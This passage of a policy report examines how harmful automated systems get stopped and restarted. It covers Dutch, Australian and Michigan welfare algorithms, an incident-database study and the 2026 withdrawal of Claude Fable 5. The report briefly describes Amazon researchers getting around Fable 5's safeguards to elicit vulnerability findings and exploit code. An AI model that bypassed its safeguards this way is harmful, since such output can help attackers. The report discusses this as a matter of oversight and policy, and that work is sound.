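Psychologists have studied a similar reluctance as escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing $20 million between a company's two divisions, one of which had been chosen for funding earlier. Students who had chosen that division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million. Those who had inherited the failing choice from somebody else gave it about $9 million.

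People are also more willing to continue a project when money has already been spent on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people whether to spend a company's last research money on an aircraft when a competitor already had a better one. 85% said yes when the project was 90% complete, compared with 17% when nothing had been spent on it. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) provides some evidence from real organisations. It followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to write off bad loans after senior executives had left.

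If these results carry over, the person who bought a model is the wrong person to decide whether to suspend it. This is a problem for hospital committees like UW Health's, which approve models and then judge how well they perform. A hospital could keep the committee's expertise but have someone who had no part in the approval make the first decision about suspension.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested ways of making people less committed to a losing choice. People became less committed when they set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if the results fell short, which is close to a written trigger. They also became less committed when they were judged by how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. An agency could judge directors this way by promising not to penalise one who followed the charter and suspended a model that later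 proved fair.

The comparison is imperfect because most of these experiments used students and imaginary money, and the failing project was losing money for the company that ran it. Our housing model may be saving the agency money while harming honest claimants, so the director could have good financial reasons to keep it as well as psychological ones. But suspending the model is easier to accept than cancelling a project, because she can restart it later.

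Algorithm aversion could also lead a director to suspend a system too readily. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to rely on a model for a whole series of later forecasts, which is closer to suspending a system than to overriding one output, and they gave up a good model too readily. But they had not bought the model and would not have been blamed for the purchase. A director who chose the model may be slower to drop it than her successor, who might do so after one embarrassing case.

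Researchers could show benefits managers a year of quarterly tables, some from a fair model and some from one with a real disparity, and ask each quarter whether to continue, restrict or suspend the model. They could tell half of the managers that they had chosen the model themselves, and give half a written trigger for suspension. About 170 managers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in justified suspensions from 50% to 65%. Including the fair models would show whether a trigger made managers better at recognising a real disparity or only more likely to suspend any model.

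## Welfare systems that were stopped in time, late or from outside

Several governments have had to decide whether to stop an automated welfare system. Amsterdam dropped a welfare-screening model after trying it on nearly 1,600 applications. Australia ran its Robodebt scheme for more than four years and claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, although government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. Rotterdam, the Dutch tax authority and the US state of Michigan stopped theirs after roughly two to six years of use.

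### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator, who may demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the faulty applications.

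Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic origin. They also chose a type of model that lets staff inspect how it works.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any bias the investigators had. The sample was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse is an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its outcome data.

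The city wanted wrongful flags to fall on an equal share of every group's applicants. This isn't quite the wrongful-flag rate, which counts only people whose applications were sound. The results for the first version of the model show how much the choice matters:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
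| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Applicants without Dutch nationality fared about 30% worse than Dutch nationals on the city's measure and 70% worse on the wrongful-flag rate. The city's measure divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, which makes the burden on applicants without Dutch nationality look lighter, because the figures imply that only 40% of their applications were sound, compared with 53% of Dutch nationals'. In the last row, Dutch nationals fared worse, because flags on their applications were more often mistaken.

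In May 2022 the analytics team tested the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also examined the caseworkers' record, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

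To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to their sound ones, and did the reverse for Western nationals. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The team tried to correct only the nationality disparity. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to go ahead with a pilot.

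The Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, had already asked the city to drop the project in March 2022. The panel argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but carried on. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the city's AI systems, warned that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to a smaller group, such as migrant women, and that this would be hard to notice.

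### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other people. Both gaps had run the other way in 2022. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but has no such simple explanation for the reversal.

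Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no new human decisions to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the government's Algorithm Register, is closer to the second account because it describes the model labeling every application before an employee checks the flagged ones. If the second account is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on caseworkers' performance in earlier years.

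The project's staff wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

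The Smart Check pilot had already ended over the summer, and the register lists September 2023 as the end date, so Groot Wassink only had to refuse a restart. That was far easier than switching off a system the city relied on. Caseworkers still knew how to screen applications, and the city did not yet depend on the projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It had spent an estimated €535,000 on the system, a small enough sum to write off.

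He also had results broken down by group, and a condition that the city be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project manager admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. An agency that instead required proof of discrimination before stopping could have continued on the same results. The pilot was too small to settle whether the model discriminated. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, for example, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

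The following summer, the city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, published a more favourable account of the pilot. *Slimme Check* (2024) reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that wrongful flags fell and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may disagree about performance because they used different benchmarks, particularly if there were no parallel decisions. The less favourable account is better supported because Lighthouse Reports published its method and the results by group, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own figures.

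Openresearch.amsterdam also credits the city council, whose concerns it says reflected those of the Participation Council. But by the site's timeline, the alderman decided to end the project in November and the city council agreed five months later. Council members had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The Participation Council changed which variables the model used, but for 20 months the city had ignored its advice to stop. De Zwart's formal recommendation to end the project reached the city a few weeks before the decision and may have had more influence.

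### Going back to caseworkers

Groot Wassink's decision left screening to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said the outcome was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias and has postponed it several times.

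This is a good argument for repairing the manual process, but a weaker one for keeping the model. In the pilot, the model was biased against the same two groups as the caseworkers were, sent more people to investigators and chose them no better. Applicants probably lost little when the city gave it up. They might have lost a good deal if the internal test results had held up in live use. Even then, requiring certainty that the model was fair would have ruled it out, because no amount of data can prove that a system treats every group alike. The city could instead have set the largest gap between groups it would accept and held its caseworkers to the same limit.

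### When and why Rotterdam stopped

Rotterdam used its model to rank about 30,000 people who were already receiving welfare. The model used 315 factors, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and the city re-examined roughly the top 1,000 people each year. Thousands of people went through these checks and hundreds lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

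Published accounts differ on when the city stopped using the model, with dates ranging from 2021 to 2023. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article in the local-government trade press, says the city took the model out of use immediately after a critical audit in 2021. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021. The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* gives February 2022. The Pulitzer Center article on Amsterdam says that Lighthouse's investigation, published in 2023, forced the city to suspend the model, which can't be right if the city had already suspended it in 2021.

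The city built a new model each year and then worked through a list of names, which explains most of the other differences. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's own privacy review, says that staff developed the last version in 2020 and finished the resulting checks during 2021. The model could therefore be "on hold" while investigators were still calling in people selected by it. The 2022 date may mark only the formal end.

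Accounts also differ on why Rotterdam paused the model. Internal auditors in February 2021 and the city's independent auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, that April both asked how the city was preventing bias. The Rekenkamer's report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that nobody had final responsibility for the city's algorithms or evaluated whether they worked better than older methods. It warned that low literacy, one of the model's inputs, could act as a proxy and bias the results. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) presents the pause as a response to this report. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, which is compatible with Pulitzer Center's account.

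The city does not seem to have compared outcomes, however. Its data scientists had written a program to check whether the high-risk list over-represented any group, but the city confirmed that it never used the program. Lighthouse Reports later showed that being a woman, a parent, young or weak in Dutch raised a person's score, but it had no data on how often the model was wrong about each group. Rotterdam appears to have suspended the model because its inputs looked dangerous, without measuring whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

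Rotterdam lost little by suspending its model, since the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find 10 faulty cases in every 100, such a model finds 15. The city switched to random selection, which by design spreads the burden of checks evenly.

At the council's request, the city began work on a replacement in late 2021 and planned to train it only on the results of random checks. The alderman and the official in charge of the process were to decide whether to use it. By mid-2023 the city had paused the work. It later abandoned the project because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would reveal people's origins, and the suspension of the original system became permanent. A later audit still found the city's internal oversight weak, according to Gemeente.nu, and counted more than 60 algorithms that might carry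 risks.

Nissewaard, a smaller municipality nearby, stopped its own welfare algorithm in 2021 after a review found, among other things, that it gave different results for the same input. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government said that a municipality's mayor and aldermen are the first to be responsible for such systems, and that the local council and the national data protection authority provide further checks. Any of these bodies could have tested for the inconsistency by asking for the same file to be scored twice.

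### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for daycare and claim part of the cost back from the state. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out possibly fraudulent claims, according to the paper *AI Debris* (2026). OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* describes how the model disproportionately flagged parents without Dutch nationality. The authority stopped families' payments and demanded back money they had already spent, often tens of thousands of euros. Until 2019 it read the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance.

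Estimates of the number wrongly accused range from more than 20,000 families to nearly 35,000 parents. How much the model contributed is less certain. Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012, according to Heikkilä (2022). The authority began using the model a year later, so the model can't have started her case. The authority had been wrongly reclaiming money since the late 2000s, and in 2013 it received a larger budget on condition that it reduce fraud. Suspending the model would have spared some families, but the staff, the budget target and the harsh repayment rule would have remained.

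People inside and outside the authority had warned about its conduct well before 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of more than 200 families, and Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Members of parliament and journalists kept up the pressure. A parliamentary committee concluded that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

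In February 2020 the district court in The Hague stopped another Dutch system, SyRI, by striking down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life. SyRI pooled data from several agencies to find people at high risk of fraud, and operated only in neighbourhoods with many poor households. The judges noted a risk of unintended bias against poorer people and immigrants, and did not need figures on how many people had been wrongly flagged to reach their decision.

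A more recent Dutch case suggests that a table alone may not lead anyone to act. In October 2026 journalists revealed that UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily than others. The board had held an internal analysis of this since the previous December, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The minister called for an investigation only after the press had the figures. The board could have asked for one itself during the preceding ten months or so, whether or not software influenced the fines.

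### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging income, without machine learning. The tax office had records of people's annual income, but their benefits depended on their income in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported nothing. She would appear to have concealed A$13,000 and would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

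The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, established that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention this advice. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had seen a document saying the scheme might need a change in the law, and the commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding.

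The warnings continued after the launch. Frontline staff objected that the debts were wrong. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. His ruling was in effect an override, but the department kept running the system with the same method. It did not appeal, so no higher court examined the question. The commission also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme that year. In 2018 a law firm hired by the Department of Social Services again advised, in a draft, that the averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the draft finalised.

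Ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, and Kathryn Campbell, who led the Department of Human Services until 2017, could at least have sought a legal opinion. The commission concluded that she did nothing of substance when she learned of the problem. It blamed much of this on the pursuit of savings that the government had already counted in its budget. Stopping the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere and admitting that the debts were unlawful.

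A court case brought the scheme to an end. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped Deanna Amato challenge her debt. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September that the method was unlawful. In November, almost five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone and conceded the case.

Robodebt's central fault threatened anyone whose earnings varied during the year and was not a disparity between groups. A single worked example like the student's was enough to reveal it. Better statistics would not have helped the officials, who already had the legal advice. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include power, knowledge and the right intentions, and the officials had the first two but lacked the third.

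### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers'. It sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

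According to the Pulitzer Center article, Michigan falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud. MiDAS decided 40,195 cases without any human involvement, and the agency's own 2017 review found that 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, or staff may have handled different kinds of case, but a process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is still a very poor safeguard.

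The agency had the evidence it needed throughout, because claimants were appealing and judges were overturning findings of fraud. But many people didn't see the accusation until the state took their money, and by then the deadline to appeal had often passed. In April 2015 a group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court, and in late summer the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. It kept using MiDAS for other work, so it restricted the system rather than suspending it.

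### Five stops compared

| System | Who held the data | Who could stop it | What prompted the stop | How long it took | What people already harmed received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The city's welfare department | The alderman for social affairs | Pilot results by group | A pilot of a few months, then a refusal to restart | No known scheme |
| Rotterdam | The city's welfare department | The alderman and senior officials, though nobody had final responsibility | Two audits and the city's own concerns about bias | About four years of use, and a few months after the first audit | No known scheme; the city denies wrongly labelling anyone |
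| Childcare benefits | The tax authority | Its managers and ministers | Parliament and the press | About six years of use, and two after the 2017 warnings | At least €30,000 for each parent recognised as a victim |
| Robodebt | Two federal departments | Their heads and ministers | A court case | More than four years of use, and nearly five after the first legal advice | Refunds and two compensation settlements |
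| Michigan | The state unemployment agency | Its director and the state government | Probably a lawsuit | Nearly two years of use, and a few months after the lawsuit | Refunds, and a settlement seven years later |

In all five cases the organisation using the system held the data and had the power to stop it. The two Dutch cities acted on audits or test results. The three larger programmes continued until lawsuits, journalists or parliament made them too difficult to defend. Those programmes were also collecting money, while Smart Check had not yet saved anything and Rotterdam's model was barely better than random selection. A director whose model is due to save millions this year will probably face much more resistance than Groot Wassink did.

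Outsiders were slow to intervene partly because they saw only individual cases. Carney could identify Robodebt's fault from one file because it lay in the scheme's arithmetic and legal basis, but nobody could have found the nationality gap in the first Smart Check model by examining individual cases.

### People already harmed

Stopping a system doesn't necessarily close the cases it has already opened. Rotterdam's investigators kept working through the model's last list in 2021. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman selected by the model, had to explain why her brother had given her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Her case stayed open for more than five months and the investigators found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center story on Rotterdam. A city that suspends a model because its choices may be biased could also cancel the checks that rest only on those choices, and check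 those people later only if they are picked at random.

Rotterdam has not accepted that it has anything to put right. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the council, the mayor and aldermen said that nobody had been wrongly branded a fraudster, because a re-examination is a periodic conversation and not a fraud investigation. They added that these conversations mostly uncover mistakes. The trade union FNV (2021) had already made the same observation as an argument against risk profiling. The city's wording matters for remedy because it leaves no recognised group of victims. But it does not change the five months of worry Ceelie had, or how much money people lost when they lost their benefits.

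Refunds are the simplest remedy when an agency has taken money. Australia collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people and paid it back from 2020. A class action settled in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 each if shared among everyone who had paid. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission's findings strengthened the claimants' case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Michigan refunded about US$21 million after its review and agreed to a further US$20 million settlement in 2022, after the state's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages.

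The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show greater losses. A flat payment spares people from proving every loss, which is important when the agency's own records are poor. The government still had to decide who qualified, and many families waited years for an answer. Leysner's ordeal lasted nine years. Compensation also could not repair a marriage or give back the years a family had spent in debt.

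An agency has to find people before it can compensate them, and claimants often don't know that a model chose them. One Rotterdam resident, Oran, fought an accusation for three years and eventually got back the €6,000 the city had withheld. He had to request his risk scores to learn how he had been selected. The scores were high, but he had been selected because staff chose to investigate single men, not because the model picked him. Agencies therefore need to record how they selected each person and keep the record long enough to contact everyone affected after a stop. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have covered only a small part of the time that any of the four longer-running systems was in use.

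### What five cases can't show

These five cases are well known because Robodebt, the childcare scandal and Michigan's system did enormous damage, and because the two cities let journalists examine their models. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities and says only Rotterdam gave it that level of access at the time. An agency that sees bad results and quietly turns its model off won't appear in a public inquiry, and neither will one that successfully hides bad results. The set therefore doesn't show that two in five agencies act on their own evidence.

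The comparison also doesn't show why Amsterdam stopped so early. The city had results by group, but it was also running a small pilot, had little money at stake and could see what had happened elsewhere. Any of these might have been decisive. The three Dutch cases also aren't independent, because the childcare scandal made every later welfare algorithm in the country politically dangerous. If the cabinet had not recently resigned, Amsterdam might have given the Smart Check team its 12 months. The team might then have produced a fairer process than the caseworkers', but the early stop left that untested.

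Records also become scarcer after a shutdown. *AI Debris* observes that reporting covers bias incidents in detail but includes almost nothing about what happens inside the organisation afterwards. Public registers could provide some of this information if agencies filled them in honestly. In its register entry, Rotterdam explains that it could not rule out bias. Amsterdam gives an end date for Smart Check but no reason for ending it, and still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

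## How often AI systems are stopped, by whom, and how they restart

The five welfare systems are too few and too famous to show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez's final analysis covered 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. In 972 of them (80%), nothing stopped the system.

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, the oldest from 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then read the reports on the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. The analysis left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the rest, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements, some personally and the others by written rules. An apology,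 an internal review, a later patch or a lawsuit did not count as a stop.

### Who stopped the 241 systems

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision | 76 | 32% | 6% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% | 5% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% | 3% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% | 3% |
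| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% | 3% |

Built-in technical stops, the nearest thing to a "kill switch", were the rarest kind. Institutions made the other 209 stops. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

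Our director's decision to suspend the housing model would resemble those in the top row, though a coder might put it in the second row because she works for a public agency. The two rows together cover 11% of incidents. Perez doesn't say how many of these decisions followed a review of outcome data, but the examples suggest that many followed a public scandal or an accident.

Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims. The table records the formal act that ended a system's use, which isn't always the reason it ended. For example, the table lists Robodebt under court orders, although the Australian government had stopped raising debts by averaging income shortly before the court ruled.

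### Why nobody stopped the other 972

All 972 systems could in principle have been stopped. In 340 incidents (35%), somebody had a switch or a legal power to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632 (65%), nobody had put the means to stop it in place. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology.

Perez uses "missing authority" to mean that the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the power to require its use. One example is COMPAS, which scores the risk that a person will reoffend. Defendants challenged it, but Wisconsin's highest court let judges continue to use it in sentencing, with some cautions. No institution was responsible for reviewing the tool and withdrawing it if necessary.

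Yet a court system that had adopted COMPAS could presumably have dropped it, so a coder could also classify this as an available but unused stop. The two models classified 273 of the 972 incidents differently on this point. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted such cases as unused stops, which made missing authority look less common.

If nobody can compel an organisation to stop its AI system, a legislature can give a regulator that power. But the five welfare agencies already had the power to stop their own systems. Robodebt's claimants needed officials willing to use it, or an outsider who could force them to.

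What was missing also depended on the kind of harm:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

An agency can use its existing software to switch off a model that holds up benefit payments. By contrast, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, killing the Tesla's driver. To stop the car in time, Tesla would have needed a detection method that did not yet exist. Physical harm can also occur without a moving machine. Chatbots accounted for 18 of the 51 technical gaps in that row, mostly in cases involving self-harm or bad medical advice.

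Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assisted a human decision and 18% for other tools. Perez treats this result cautiously because the two models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was. A benefits screening system would belong to one of the two less autonomous groups.

### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only reported incidents, so it may understate how often organisations stop faulty AI systems. It includes some near misses, but a director who suspends a model after reading a quarterly table is unlikely to make the news. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 organisations find a serious fault in an AI system, and 600 of them switch it off. If the database receives reports of 5% of those 600 cases and half of the other 400, it will hold 30 stops and 200 failures to stop. The apparent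 rate of stopping would be 13%, when the true rate was 60%.

The definition of a stop also excludes some decisions that most people would call stops. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in California collided with a small child, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was complete before the robots were withdrawn. However, the 76 private decisions include Uber's suspension of its driverless testing in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both organisations took a whole system out of use after an injury, and it is unclear why only one decision qualifies.

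This rule matters a great deal for suspensions based on outcome data, because such data always describe people the system has already affected. Our director's suspension would count if a coder saw the wrongful six-week holds as a continuing pattern of harm, but not if the coder saw each hold as a completed harm. We therefore can't read the 80% figure as the share of organisations that kept a harmful system running.

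Agreement between the two models was moderate. In 80% of incidents, they gave the same answer about what stopped the system, but because most incidents had no stop, random guesses in the same proportions would have matched about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. On what could have stopped the system, the models agreed in 60% of incidents, and kappa was 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

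The finding that most incidents had no stop holds despite this uncertainty. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. Across all incidents, the share with no stop rises to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way.

The finding about missing authority is much less certain because it results partly from a coding rule. The rule classifies the spread of deepfakes and other AI-generated content through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content and a way to enforce that duty across borders. But nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads, so a different coder might say that the main thing missing is technology.

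Perez tested the rule by reclassifying as technical gaps the 78 cases it had settled after the models disagreed, which lowers the share with authority missing from 80% to 68%. But the models also applied the rule on their own, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Reclassifying those 249 as technical gaps would lower the share to 41%, while excluding them would lower it to 67%. The 41% figure is pessimistic, since some of those cases might have been coded as legal gaps without the rule, but the claim that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes.

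The rule also affects the 92% for economic harms, since that category includes some of the AI-generated content. The figure may therefore not describe systems like those a benefits agency uses. The study has no separate results for systems that treated groups unequally.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Perez counted stops but not restarts, and found no AI law or standard specifying who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Two American events in 2026, neither of which concerned a disparity between groups, show how companies and governments managed without such rules.

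On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

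According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published the directive or any specific finding of its own.

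The company's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, the Miami Herald reported. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve each organisation that used it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

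By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to an older model. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The journalists Frenkel and Swanson reported that his letter also listed promises from Anthropic, including promises to look for security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards for future models. Because the original directive is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the government set these conditions at the start or negotiated them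 later.

### Who should decide

The administration blamed the shutdown on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A former administration official told the outlet that President Trump would force changes on a company that was slow to address problems, and that the controls would be hard to remove if Anthropic kept dismissing concerns.

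Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary whose bureau administers export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore stop the models and decide when they returned.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a statutory process. On the day the government lifted the controls, the company called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score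 low on the first measure.

If both sides had agreed on a scale in advance, they could have argued about something other than recklessness. But the companies drafting the scale would also supply much of the evidence, and they lose money whenever a model is offline. The government also has a reasonable argument for speed. If a technique really did let anyone attack a power grid, a department that had to finish a long review first would act too late.

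Perez proposes emergency orders that could satisfy both concerns. An authority could act quickly, but each order would include the reasons for it, the conditions for restarting, and who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless fresh evidence justified renewing it. Perez designed these orders for companies that supply computing power and other infrastructure, but they would also suit model developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill introduced in Congress in July, would give a company a decision on its appeal within five days, but it has no time limit on the shutdown and no restart conditions.

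The episode also shows that a partial restriction works only if someone can apply it. The government restricted the models by nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check, so millions of permitted users could have lost access along with the prohibited ones. The eventual fix restricted Fable 5 by type of request, which the classifiers could already do. If the government and the company had started with that restriction, they might have avoided most of the disruption.

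### Waymo's two returns to the freeway

California's restriction on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was easier to apply because a car's software can keep it off particular roads. It was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had stopped freeway rides in the state.

In May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The company took its cars off those freeways, updated the software and was about to return them at the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. In early November, three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) considered these recurring incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety."

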